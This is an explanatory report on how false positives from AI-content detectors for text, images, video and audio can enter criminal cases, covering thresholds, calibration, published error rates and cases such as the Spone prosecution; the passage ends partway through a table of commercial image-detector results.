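# False positives from AI detectors as criminal evidence in weak justice systems

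## What is a detector false positive, and how does it become evidence?

An AI-content detector is software that estimates whether artificial intelligence made or altered a text, image, video or voice recording. Teachers and publishers use detectors on submissions, and fact-checkers use them on viral clips. Police, prosecutors and courts have reasons to use them too, because defendants claim that recordings are fake and some countries now punish people for making or spreading certain deepfakes. A deepfake is synthetic or heavily altered media realistic enough to give a false impression of what somebody did or said. Detectors are one kind of AI forensic tool. These tools produce leads or evidence for criminal cases, and they include the software that matches a face on a security camera to a name.

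A false positive occurs when a detector flags genuine material as AI-made, or when a matching tool flags an innocent person as the culprit. A false negative is the opposite mistake, in which AI-made material passes as genuine or the tool misses a true match. A newsroom may lose a story to a false positive, but a criminal defendant can spend months in custody. Whether anyone catches the error may depend less on the software than on whether the accused has a lawyer, an expert, access to the case file and time to challenge the result.

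A genuine recording can contain AI processing, because phone cameras already use AI to adjust light and focus (Reuters Institute, *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections*, 2024). *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a deepfake by whether it creates a credible false impression about who did what, when or where. Criminal courts should use that test. A tool that flags a night-mode video as "AI-altered" could be correct about the processing while the accusation based on that flag is false.

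### From score to label

A detector takes in a file or pasted text and computes a score. Hive, for example, sells tools that check images and video. According to its *AI-Generated and Deepfake Content Detection Playground*, the software splits a video into frames and gives each frame two confidence values between 0 and 1, one for "AI-generated" and one for "not AI-generated", which sum to 1. The score becomes a label only when somebody picks a threshold above which the tool reports a positive. Hive's *Image and Video Detection* recommends that customers start with 0.9 for a still image, or 0.9 on any single frame of a video, and adjust from there.

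Suppose a genuine clip of 900 frames scores 0.91 on one blurred frame and below 0.2 on all the others. The recommended rule labels the whole clip AI-generated because of that one frame. An officer copies the label into a report but leaves out the 899 low scores. Longer clips have more frames that could score above the threshold and trigger the same error.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, set out the arithmetic for text, and it carries over to other media. Call the score s and the threshold τ. The false positive rate is the probability that s ≥ τ when the item is genuine, and the false negative rate is the probability that s < τ when the item is AI-made. Accuracy is the share of all items that the tool labels correctly. Here is an invented detector, run on 1,000 genuine and 1,000 AI-made items at three settings:

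| Threshold | Genuine items flagged | AI-made items passed | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 10% | 2% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 20 | 100 | 2% | 10% | 94% |
| 0.95 | 5 | 300 | 0.5% | 30% | about 85% |

At 0.5 and at 0.8 the vendor can advertise the same accuracy, yet the lower setting wrongly flags five times as many genuine items. The strictest setting has the worst accuracy and is the safest for an innocent person whose real video somebody calls fake. Accuracy is therefore close to useless as a guide to the danger of a false accusation. (The even split is artificial too. What share of flagged items are really fakes depends on how common fakes are among the files that police submit.)

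The same trade-off appears in real tools. When Jabarian and Imas raised the threshold of OriginalityAI, a commercial text detector, from 0.1 to 0.9, its false positive rate fell from 0.27 to 0.11 percent, but the share of passages by the AI model Claude Opus 4 that it missed rose from 30 to 42 percent. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains that as long as some human and some machine output looks alike, moving the threshold only exchanges one error for the other.

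A detector's threshold affects who is harmed by its errors, and vendors leave much of that choice to the customer. GPTZero's *How do I turn the probabilities from your API into outcomes?* (2025), a help page from a text-detector vendor, explains how to make the tool more or less sensitive. It discourages more sensitivity in academic use because missing an AI essay is better than wrongly accusing a student. That reasoning applies even more strongly to a prosecution, but the highest threshold doesn't always protect the innocent, because a forged voice message that passes as genuine can also convict someone.

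A threshold that works in one setting does not carry over to another. Jabarian and Imas computed the best threshold for each tool and genre, and for the detector Pangram it ranged from 0.002 on restaurant reviews to 1.0 on novels. Pangram separated their samples so cleanly that the exact value hardly mattered, but it matters more for a weaker tool. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), two classifiers left at the usual threshold of 0.5 flagged 7.6 and 9.9 percent of human-written Kazakh passages. One careful alternative is to set the threshold using material known to be human. *IdeaLens* (2026) does this with 80,000 human documents, choosing each threshold so that 1 percent of them are wrongly flagged. That rate applies to similar documents, so a police force would need its own collection of genuine statements or phone clips to do the same.

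### Why "98 percent AI" is not a 98 percent chance

In February 2026 the Indian organisation CyberPeace checked a viral clip in which a family lets off firecrackers in front of a new car and the car catches fire. Its researchers found no news reports of the incident, and noticed that the number plate was unreadable and that the fire started only after the firecrackers had gone out. They then ran two detectors. Hive Moderation gave a 98.7 percent likelihood that the video was AI-generated, and Undetectable.ai gave 77 percent, according to CyberPeace's *AI-Created Video Falsely Shows Car Catching Fire During Celebration* (2026). CyberPeace concluded that the clip was AI-made, and the other clues support that, so this is not a false positive.

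A detector's score depends on the tool as well as the clip. Detectors may use different clues, so the gap between the two figures doesn't by itself prove that either is wrong. But a magistrate who saw only Hive's figure would think the clip was almost certainly fake, while one who saw only the figure from Undetectable.ai would think there was almost a one in four chance that the fire was real. An officer who applied Hive's cut-off of 0.9 to the Undetectable.ai score would have passed the clip as genuine.

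According to Schnell, a result such as "98 percent AI" may be a model score rescaled to look like a percentage, a rank within some reference collection, an estimate of how many sentences look AI-like, or a quantity calibrated on quite different material. Most people read it as the probability that AI made the item. Some vendors admit the ambiguity. GPTZero has explained that a bare "50%" could mean that the detector is half confident or that AI wrote half the text. Pangram 4 reports shares of the text, and *IdeaLens* turns them into a verdict by adding the AI-written share to half the AI-assisted share and labelling the text AI if the sum is at least 0.5. Under this rule, a witness statement that is 40 percent AI-written, 20 percent AI-assisted and 40 percent the witness's own words would be labelled AI.

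GPTZero says that when its current detector gives a prediction at 90 percent, it is right 90 percent of the time on similar documents. A vendor can achieve this by calibration, which means adjusting scores until they match observed frequencies, but the match may not hold for different material. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, tested three deepfake detectors on fakes made by many different programs. The worse a detector was at spotting a given program's fakes, the further its scores were from the real frequencies, with correlations of −0.95 to −0.98. Labelled examples from the same program corrected the scores. A police laboratory with an unfamiliar clip has no such examples, because nobody there knows which program made the clip, or whether it is fake at all.

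Even a well-calibrated percentage depends on an assumption about how common fakes are. Forensic scientists prefer to report a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the item is AI-made than if it is genuine. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) explains that a score between 0 and 1 cannot substitute for this ratio.

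The accused will also find a detector's result hard to dispute. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) observes that AI-text detectors cite no evidence that anyone could cross-check. They return a label and a score, whereas a plagiarism checker can show the copied passage.

### How a false positive does harm

A false positive becomes evidence most directly when someone is charged with making or spreading a deepfake and the material is in fact real. In a well-documented case that involved no detector, prosecutors in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, accused Raffaela Spone in March 2021 of sending faked photos and videos of her daughter's cheerleading rivals. *A Bucks County woman created ‘deepfake’ videos to harass rivals* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021) reported the accusation. The images were real, as Gizmodo later reported. The arresting officer told the Daily Dot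 that he had judged the footage fake with his "naked eye", a human error that a good detector might well have prevented. The case is relevant because a detector's false positive would enter a prosecution at the same point and face the same checks.

A false positive can also turn the person who made or shared a genuine recording into a suspect. In October 2026, Delhi police arrested a man for allegedly circulating an AI-generated video of a person in police uniform misbehaving with a woman at a protest (webindia123, 2026, *Man detained for allegedly circulating AI-generated video of cop misbehaving with woman*). They also had about 300 posts taken down (Waje, 2026, *Delhi Police gets 300 social media posts taken down*). The video may well be fabricated, and this arrest should not be counted as a false positive. But in July the same force had rebutted at least 15 viral claims about protests,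 including videos alleging assaults by officers, and promised legal action against people who deliberately spread doctored material (Mehrotra, 2026, *Delhi Police debunks 15 ‘fake news’ claims amid CJP protest*). When police decide whether a recording of police is real, a mistaken flag can clear the officer and incriminate the witness.

Other harms are easier to infer than to document. A phone video may show the accused across town at the time of the crime, but if a detector wrongly flags it as AI-generated, the investigator may leave it out of the file. This error is probably the hardest to find afterwards, because the video never reaches a court where someone could defend it. With face matching and similar tools, the false positive is the accused person, whom investigators pursue because the software returned their name.

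False positives can also help the guilty. Gazis and colleagues describe how real recordings become easier to dismiss once everyone knows that fakes exist, and how public figures exploit the doubt to escape accountability, an effect researchers call the liar's dividend. A detector's false positive adds documentary support to the denial. A defendant facing a genuine, incriminating video can also run it through several detectors until one flags it. If ten free tools each flagged 5 percent of genuine clips, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would flag this clip would be about 40 percent. Real tools probably share some of their mistakes, which would lower the figure, but a lawyer needs only one false positive. A complainant, or an officer who already believes the clip is fake, can do the same.

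### From complaint to verdict

A typical case starts with a complaint, and the complainant may already have run the clip through a free detection website. Nobody has to check the result at this stage. Arrest usually requires reasonable suspicion or something close to it, and a report labelling the clip "AI-generated" will often be enough. Whether the arrest is lawful depends on whether the officer had grounds, which is a separate question from how often the tool errs.

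At the bail hearing, a judge or magistrate decides whether to release the accused, normally from a police summary and often within minutes. The court may consider the strength of the evidence, but no one has to test it. The prosecutor is generally the first official with a duty that bears on the detector result, because a prosecutor must be satisfied that the evidence could support a conviction before going ahead. A prosecutor can meet that duty by reading the file, which contains the detector's label. Where police bring charges themselves, this check is missing.

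A guilty plea can end the case before anyone tests the detector's result. A court that accepts a plea ordinarily confirms that the defendant understands it and, in many places, that some facts support it, but it doesn't examine the tool. Trial is the first stage at which the rules clearly require someone to ask whether the result is reliable. In adversarial systems, where the two sides run the case, the judge mostly asks when the defence objects, so in many courts testing depends on the defendant, who has the fewest resources to request it. In systems where the judge leads the inquiry, the court can appoint its own expert, but it often doesn't have to.

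In Spone's case, an untested claim that a video was a deepfake became part of a criminal prosecution. The district attorney appeared to suggest at a press conference that investigators had analysed the video's metadata, the technical information stored with a file. But the arresting officer told the Daily Dot that police had never found the supposed deepfake, only a phone recording of the video playing on what looked like a laptop. Prominent makers of deepfakes also disputed that the video was one. Prosecutors retreated from the claim in court in May 2021, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bucks County woman heading to trial for cyber harassment* (2021). They dropped the charges that rested on doctored images. In March 2022 a court convicted Spone of misdemeanour harassment for the anonymous messages she had sent and sentenced her to three years' probation.

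### What makes a justice system weak

Spone had advantages that many defendants lack. The accusation against her made international news, which brought in outsiders who knew what a deepfake looks like. She also had a lawyer when her trial opened, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bucks cheerleading mom goes on trial for allegedly harassing her daughter’s rivals* (2022).

For judging AI evidence, a justice system is weak if the accused rarely has the lawyer, expert, disclosure or time needed to contest technical evidence. The lawyer has to know that a detector's label comes from a score and a threshold, and ask for both. The expert has to be able to run the original file through the detector again, preferably alongside genuine recordings from the same kind of phone. Disclosure has to include the tool's name and version, its raw output and the file itself, because an expert can't test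 a bare statement that analysis found the clip to be AI-generated. Time matters because a person in custody may plead guilty to get out before any of this happens.

The definition depends on the defendant's position, so it doesn't classify whole countries. A businessman with private counsel may be well placed to contest a detector in a country whose courts are badly underfunded. A poor defendant in a rich country, jailed because he can't pay bail and represented by a lawyer with a hundred other clients, may have no practical way to contest it.

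## How often do text detectors flag human writing?

In published tests on writing from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, text detectors' false positive rates range from zero to 100 percent. Most of that variation comes from differences in how the tools work, their thresholds and the kind of writing tested. The texts in criminal cases are mostly confessions, witness statements, complaints, threatening messages and lawyers' filings, and researchers rarely test detectors on any of these.

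### Detectors that measure predictability

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, assigns a probability to every possible next word given the words so far. Chatbots mostly write by picking likely words, so another language model can predict their prose fairly well. One family of detectors relies on this. The software runs the questioned text through a language model word by word (strictly, token by token, and a token can be part of a word) and records the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. The usual summary of these numbers is perplexity:

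perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities of a text's words, so predictable text has low perplexity. A detector that uses this measure flags any text below its threshold. If the words of a four-word phrase have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5, its perplexity is about 1.9. Replacing the second word with an odd one that has a probability of 0.01 raises the perplexity to about 4.7. One odd word barely changes the perplexity of a long essay, but in a 50-word statement a few stock phrases can determine whether the detector flags it.

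Detectors have flagged the US Constitution as AI-written because its wording is so predictable. Edward Tian, who created GPTZero, told Ars Technica that the text appears so often in language models' training data that they can predict nearly every word of it (the AI Incident Database reproduces the article). Police cautions and quoted sections of a penal code also recur often, so they are probably open to the same mistake.

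Raw perplexity is also unreliable because an unusual subject is hard to predict whoever writes about it. Binoculars, an open detector, corrects for this with a pair of models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes its score as the text's perplexity divided by its cross-perplexity. One model supplies the perplexity. The other makes its own predictions at each point in the text, and the cross-perplexity measures how unlikely those predictions are according to the first model. A low ratio means that the real words were about as easy to predict as a machine's guesses, so the detector flags the text. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Who Wrote That?*, the developers reported that Binoculars catches over 90 percent of ChatGPT's output with a false positive rate of 0.01 percent. They also cautioned against using any detector, including Binoculars,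 without human supervision.

### Detectors trained on examples

Pangram and many free detectors are classifiers. Developers collect texts whose origin they know, label each one human or AI, and adjust a neural network until its output matches the labels. The developers don't specify which features the network should use, so it can pick up any difference between the two sets, including ones unrelated to authorship.

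The classifier in the Kazakh study from the previous section wrongly flagged 7.6 percent of full-length human passages, and 24.4 percent once Mansur Ozaman, the study's author, cut them to their first 50 words. In the training data, 18.5 percent of the AI passages were shorter than 120 words, compared with 0.5 percent of the human ones, so the classifier had apparently learned, in part, to treat short texts as AI-written. Ozaman also fitted a much simpler model to 23 surface features, such as punctuation and the spread of sentence lengths. It rated an AI passage more likely to be AI-written than a human one about 98 percent of the time, and he attributes part of this success to the genre and form of the passages.

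Page layout can cause errors too. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, removed headers, formatting marks and printed questions from about 37,000 university essays before relying on the detectors' labels. This changed 1,015 labels, 865 of them from AI to not AI. Visokay and colleagues found that one classifier's false positives clustered on particular websites, which suggests that site templates caused them. Police statement forms also have printed headings and declarations, which the detector will process if an officer scans the whole sheet.

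### Why a confession could look machine-made

*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) lists formal, formulaic and second-language prose as prone to false positives, mostly because such writing is predictable. Formal documents reuse set phrases, and second-language writers tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences and to repeat themselves more.

A statement that an officer takes down can have all of these traits. The officer may put the speaker's account into the station's usual phrases, arrange it by time and place, translate it from another language and close with a standard declaration. The result is often short as well. Detectors therefore probably have a higher false positive rate on these statements, at least if they test for predictability. This is an inference. No published study seems to have run detectors on police statements or confessions known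 to be written by humans, so nobody can give a court the rate.

A direct test on legal filings found few false positives. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran Pangram on a random sample of 1,600 US federal civil complaints, 800 of which came from before the spread of AI writing. Pangram flagged one of those 800. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark the study cites for Pangram's accuracy contained no legal text. That is a fair criticism of the benchmark, but the 800 older complaints are legal text, so they answer most of the objection about false positives. However, they were written in English by people who managed to file in federal court, so they are very different from a confession dictated at night in a second language.

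Simpler methods do worse on the same sort of document. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) scored 12,842 complaints by people without lawyers on three supposed signs of AI drafting: even sentence lengths, words that chatbots overuse and a varied vocabulary. (Older tests instead treat a limited vocabulary as a sign of machine writing.) About 2 percent of complaints from before ChatGPT passed the cut-off on all three signs. Cohen-Sasson says the score doesn't detect actual AI use, and subtracts the earlier rate from the later one to estimate how far AI drafting has spread among filers as a group. A court can't make that correction for a single document.

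A statement can also contain AI wording that its supposed author never asked for. Resch's *Generative Suspicion* describes US police departments adopting AI that translates witness statements and drafts investigative narratives. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After an AI model lightly refined the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64 percent and GPTZero 38 percent. The detectors were arguably right, since AI had edited the text. But if police suspect a complainant of inventing a story with a chatbot, a flag caused by translation software is as misleading as any false positive.

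### From the 2023 essays to current commercial tools

People still most often quote a figure from 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English test. The average false positive rate was 61.3 percent, according to Schnell. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the essays, and at least one flagged 89. When the researchers had ChatGPT improve the essays' vocabulary, the average rate fell to 11.6 percent, so actual AI help made the essays look more human to the detectors. Mikros mistakenly reports that one detector flagged nearly 98 percent of the essays, when that is the share flagged by at least one of the seven. A defence lawyer who repeats this mistake will be easy to correct.

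Schnell warns that these results needn't hold for current systems, and for the best commercial tools they don't seem to. Isley and colleagues tested GPTZero 3.9 and Pangram 3.1 on essays of 250 to 500 words from applicants to an American master's programme. They treated any flag on an essay from 2020 to 2022 as a false positive, because ChatGPT came out one day before the 2022 deadline. The ranges below are the lowest and highest yearly rates:

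| What counts as a positive | Essays flagged | Applicants with at least one flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

GPTZero and Pangram both perform very well on the strict "AI" label. They were also no more likely to flag writing by international applicants or by people who had taken the TOEFL or IELTS language tests, a bias that the 2023 result had led people to worry about. GPTZero gave the researchers free access, but the Pangram results were similar. However, the applicants were competing for places at a selective American school, and their English was probably much better than a typical migrant defendant's.

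Counting the label "mixed" as a flag raised Pangram's false positives at least fourteenfold. The label means that a document contains both human and AI text, and an officer could easily read it as confirmation that AI was involved. The last column matters just as much for an investigation. Each applicant submitted about five essays, and the chance that a detector would wrongly flag at least one was several times the chance for a single essay. Police who test every document on a suspect's laptop run the same risk on a larger scale.

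Visokay and colleagues ran a larger test on a later version, Pangram 4. They drew 20,100 web pages at random from archives that predate 2022, capped each at 750 words, and counted a page as flagged if Pangram labelled it AI or mixed. Pangram flagged two pages, or about 0.01 percent. The best commercial detectors now wrongly flag very few human writers on whole pages of ordinary prose, so testimony that all text detectors are little better than guesswork is out of date.

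The same company also released an open model that anyone can download, and it flagged 1,593 of those 20,100 pages. The two pages that Pangram 4 wrongly flagged were not among them. Visokay and colleagues had set the open model's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1 percent of human texts in a standard benchmark. On real pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5 percent of those written only in English and 28.5 percent of those that mixed English with another language. Courts in multilingual countries handle mixed-language documents every day. An expert witness who cites Pangram's error rate should therefore be asked which of the company's models it applies to.

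### Free and open detectors

The widest range of open tools appears in Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*. They ran 13 downloadable detectors, with no adjustment, on academic manuscripts by non-native English writers. The authors had sent the manuscripts to a professional editing service between 2018 and 2022, so each text existed in an original and an edited version. (Jeong works for Wordvice, the company that supplied them.)

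Four simple predictability tests flagged between 99.8 and 100 percent of the originals. Three trained classifiers, RoBERTa, RADAR and MAGE, flagged 93.1, 88.3 and 16.7 percent. Two more elaborate predictability tests, Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+, flagged 25.2 and 19.9 percent. The other four detectors, including Binoculars, flagged fewer than 1 percent. A detector that flags everything has the wrong threshold for the material, so the highest rates probably have more to do with default settings than with second-language English. Those rates still matter because an officer who downloads a tool gets the default settings.

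After a native speaker corrected the same manuscripts, MAGE's false positive rate fell to 7.6 percent but Fast-DetectGPT's rose to 31.6 percent, so an innocent writer can hardly rely on editing to avoid being flagged.

Results for Kazakh are worse, because the five free detectors that Ozaman downloaded had learned from English. He tested them on 1,530 human passages from before ChatGPT and on AI passages in Kazakh. The 50-word column covers 394 of the human passages, cut to their first 50 words:

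| Detector | Human passages flagged | Student reports and essays flagged | 50-word human excerpts flagged | AI passages caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMR RoBERTa | 81.4% | 70.4% | 14.2% | 52.2% |
| Desklib DeBERTa | 59.3% | 79.6% | 82.0% | 68.6% |
| Fakespot RoBERTa | 25.5% | 33.3% | 87.6% | 35.2% |
| OpenAI RoBERTa | 11.8% | 22.7% | 9.9% | 19.6% |
| HC3 RoBERTa | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

TMR RoBERTa flags human writing more often than AI writing, and it flags more than half of human texts. HC3 RoBERTa has no false positives because it never flags anything, which makes it useless for detecting AI writing. A court that hears that a tool has no false positives should ask how many AI texts it caught.

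Ozaman, a native speaker, reviewed a fresh sample of 52 human passages from this benchmark and judged only 33 of them sound. Most of the others were broken or cut off, or read like translations. Even among the 33 sound passages, TMR flagged 28 and Fakespot flagged 9. When Ozaman raised each tool's threshold so that it flagged only 1 percent of human passages in a separate sample, none caught more than 1.3 percent of the AI text.

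Binoculars did better on Kazakh after Ozaman set its threshold on Kazakh writing, but only with suitable underlying language models. With one pair of models, it flagged 0.8 percent of human passages and caught 50.3 percent of AI passages. With another pair, it distinguished human from AI writing no better than chance. He then built a detector for Kazakh that flagged 0.9 percent of human passages and caught 85.2 percent of passages from AI models represented in its training data. He could see the test results when he chose its configuration, so these figures probably overstate its accuracy somewhat. They still suggest that detectors could work in smaller languages if somebody collects local writing and calibrates on it.

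Detectors may also flag some groups of writers more often than others. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* tested OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9 percent of posts from autism forums and 1.5 percent from general forums, and it flagged shorter and more predictable posts more often. When the researchers cut longer posts to 300 words, the rates were 1.7 and 1.2 percent, and the odds of a flag were about 50 percent higher for the autism forums. The gap is real but small, and posting in an autism forum doesn't show that the writer is autistic. Some of the posts are also recent enough that a chatbot could have written them. These rates can't be assumed to apply to other detectors such as GPTZero or Pangram.

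The RoBERTa classifier that Park and colleagues tested comes from the same 2019 research. Versions of this detector have flagged under 2 percent of Reddit posts, 11.8 percent of Kazakh passages and 93.1 percent of manuscripts by non-native academics. Settings may differ between the studies, but with results this varied, a false positive rate is of little use to a court unless it was measured on writing similar to the exhibit.

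### Which tools police and courts are likely to use

Nobody seems to have surveyed which text detectors police forces, prosecutors and courts use, although Colombia's Supreme Court has used one. Price, language and convenience are probably the best guides to which ones they choose. Vendors want legal customers. Pangram's *Paralegal Guide* explains how to choose a detector for a legal team and recommends combining its results with a document's history and metadata. That's sound advice, though Pangram sells a detector. A prosecutor's office that works in English and has a software budget could well end up with one of the good detectors.

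A poorly funded police station probably won't use Pangram 4, which charges by the word. Cost was one reason Visokay and colleagues ran it on only a small sample of the 5.1 million pages they had to check. There is little evidence about free detector websites. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found no false positives from QuillBot or Copyleaks and the most from Content Detector AI, but the comparison was too small for the zeros to mean much. An officer might also ask a chatbot whether a text is AI-generated. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) lists this among the methods available to the general public. It also notes that there is little research on detectors for Arabic, which is the language of courts in more than twenty countries.

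The good detectors aren't available in some languages. When Ozaman checked in October 2026, GPTZero, Copyleaks, Originality.ai and Pangram didn't list Kazakh among their supported languages. Turnitin, which many universities use, returns no report for Kazakh text. Another vendor, with customers among Kazakh universities, advertises detection in Kazakh and claims to have cut false positives to 1 percent. An investigator in Almaty who gets no report from Turnitin can still paste the statement into a website that accepts any language and always returns a percentage.

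## How often do image, video and audio detectors call real recordings fake?

False positive rates vary widely across recent tests, most of which used small samples of genuine material. Several well-known commercial tools wrongly flagged 0 to about 14 percent of real photographs, in samples of 21 and 32. Of 32 real videos, one commercial tool flagged 3 and another flagged 19. Free research detectors at their usual settings often flagged more than half of the genuine files. Two recent multilingual tests on voice recordings give no false positive rate for any single language.

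### What the software looks for

Early deepfakes were mostly face swaps, in which a program generates a new face and pastes it over the original in every frame. The pasted area may differ from its surroundings in colour, sharpness or noise, and a faint seam can remain at its edge. Blending detectors learn to find that seam. Developers can train them without any forgeries, by blending a photograph with an altered copy of itself, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* by Miyachi and Uys (2026), who both work for BitMind, which runs a commercial detector. An image that AI generated from scratch has no seam, so blending detectors can't use this clue to identify it.

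Other detectors examine the frequencies in an image. Broad, gradual shading has a low frequency, and fine texture has a high one. Many generators build a small internal version of the picture and then enlarge it, which can leave a regular fine pattern that people don't notice. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, expose such patterns by running an image x through a noise-removing filter D, subtracting the result from the original, and measuring how strong the remainder is at each frequency:

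r = x − D(x)

S(k, l) = average of |F(k, l)|²

Here F is the Fourier transform of r, the remainder, and shows how strong each frequency in it is. The horizontal and vertical frequencies are k and l. The subtraction removes most of the scene but keeps the noise, where both cameras and generators leave traces. An unexpected peak in S suggests that software enlarged the picture or generated it.

Video gives a detector more evidence than a still image does, because a fake face may flicker or drift slightly from one frame to the next. Temporal detectors compare frames, while frame-based detectors score each frame as a separate picture and then combine the scores.

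Speech detectors look for traces that synthesis leaves in the sound. A typical synthesizer first works out how the voice's energy should spread over time and frequency, and then a program called a vocoder turns that plan into a waveform. The waveform can contain small irregularities, some at high frequencies. Newer synthesizers use a neural audio codec, which compresses speech into a string of codes and rebuilds it, leaving different traces. *Bridging the SEA Gap* (Phukan, Girish and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors trained on vocoder speech do poorly on codec speech.

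Most current detectors are classifiers and, like the text classifiers, can learn differences that have nothing to do with AI. Miyachi and Uys mention that in GenImage, a collection of millions of images, the real images turned out to differ from the fakes in compression and resolution as well.

### Why genuine files look suspicious

Police rarely get genuine images like those developers use to train detectors. Lin and colleagues compared real pictures from social media with the real pictures in standard laboratory collections. One of those collections holds sharp portraits of 1024 by 1024 pixels, and another consists mainly of celebrity portraits gathered by 2015. The social media images were mostly 720p or 480p, and the platforms had compressed them. Their frequency patterns differed clearly from those of the laboratory pictures. A detector trained on clean portraits as its examples of real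 images may therefore treat an ordinary forwarded photo as abnormal.

Messaging apps make this worse because they usually shrink a photo or video and compress it again before sending, which discards fine detail and adds the compression's own block pattern. If the recipient's phone or an officer's computer then enlarges the file, it does much the same thing that frequency detectors treat as a sign of a generator. Miyachi and Uys measured the effect of such processing with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real image. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. On one set of images, their detector's AUC fell from 0.936 to 0.855 after JPEG compression and to 0.799 after shrinking. Real and fake scores overlapped more, but the AUC doesn't distinguish extra false positives from extra missed fakes.

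Further processing doesn't always make much difference, though. Lin and colleagues compressed, blurred, recoloured and rotated their social media images and found that most detectors' AUC changed by less than 10 percent. They suggest the platforms' own processing had already done most of the damage.

Screen recording creates a new file. It compresses the picture again, replaces the original metadata and may change the frame rate. Filming a screen with a phone also captures the screen's pixel grid. Police in the Spone case had only a video filmed this way, so a detector would have examined the laptop screen as well as the video playing on it.

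Low light is another likely cause. The camera picks up more noise, and the phone smooths it away, often by merging several exposures, which can leave skin looking waxy. Moving people also blur. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) note in *VendorBench-100* that the smearing left by live face-swap software is hard to tell from ordinary webcam motion blur.

Unfamiliar faces and voices can cause errors for the same reason as unfamiliar cameras. The political images that Lin and colleagues used show mainly American politicians from a few ethnic backgrounds, so their results are weak evidence of how detectors perform on faces in Lagos or Dhaka. An audio detector may learn features of English rather than features of synthesis. Telephone calls are also harder to judge. A traditional phone line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, which removes the high frequencies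 where some traces of synthesis lie, and the phone network's codec adds distortion. A detector could then miss a cloned voice, or flag a real caller because the call sounds unlike the genuine recordings it was trained on.

### Enhanced by AI or made by AI

A phone's night mode cleans up an image made from light that reached the sensor. Sharpening and enlargement can add plausible but made-up detail, such as eyelashes or the strokes of a blurred letter. Object removal fills the gap with a made-up background, and a text-to-video generator creates the whole video. All of these may count as AI processing, and a detector's label often doesn't show which one it found.

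Researchers also disagree about what counts as fake. Deshmukh and colleagues count a real photo as fake if someone has edited part of it with a phone's AI tools, such as Samsung's Galaxy AI. Lin and colleagues label an item by what it is mainly meant to communicate, so real footage with a false caption could count as fake, and a genuine news report that shows a deepfake could count as real. The same tool could therefore do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

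Whether an edit misleads a court depends on what the photo is supposed to prove. If a witness photographs an injury and the phone removes a passer-by from the background, the photo is still good evidence of the injury, but not of who else was there.

Miyachi and Uys found that their detector's AUC rose to 0.996 after a program called GPEN enhanced the faces in their test images. The detector may be responding partly to the enhancement. If so, it might also flag a genuine portrait smoothed by a phone's beauty filter, but the AUC alone doesn't show whether it would.

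### Commercial tools

Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark of deepfakes that circulated during 2024, still shapes opinion about these tools. According to Miyachi and Uys's summary, the AUC of open-source detectors was 45 to 50 percent lower than in academic tests, and no commercial tool reached 90 percent accuracy. Vendors have updated their software since then, so these figures are out of date.

Lin and colleagues tested commercial tools in September 2025 on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes shared since 2018, mostly in the United States. The database also includes authentic material, such as images that people had called fake, so this test comes closer than most to the situation of a disputed exhibit. Outside annotators and then experts in political deepfakes decided which items were real. Paid tools did best on images, with Reality Defender the most accurate at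 93.5 percent.

The study reports no false positive rate, but one can be calculated from its other figures. Hive classified 194 of the 232 images correctly (83.62 percent), so it made 38 errors. It accepted 37 of the 200 fakes as real (18.5 percent), so the remaining error must be one real image that it flagged as fake. This arithmetic works only if the set contained 32 real images and 32 real videos, but the study's description of its data gives 18 and 27. The larger numbers are probably the ones behind the results, because a model that labelled everything fake got 86.21 percent of the images right, which is exactly 200 out of 232.

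Deshmukh and colleagues ran 36 systems on the same 100 images, 79 fake and 21 real, which they had picked to be difficult. The real ones were selfies, portraits and casual snapshots. Most of the images were tiny, with 78 of them no more than 256 pixels on the longer side. The table puts both tests together, and the counts from Lin and colleagues are derived in the way just described:

| Tool | Test | Real items flagged | Fakes missed |
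|---|---|---|---|
| Hive, images | Lin and colleagues | 1 of 32 | 18.5% |
| AI or Not, images | Lin and colleagues | 1 of 32 | 12.0% |
| Winston, images | Lin and colleagues | 2 of 32 | 43.5% |
| Reality Defender, images | Lin and colleagues | 4 of 32 | 5.5% |
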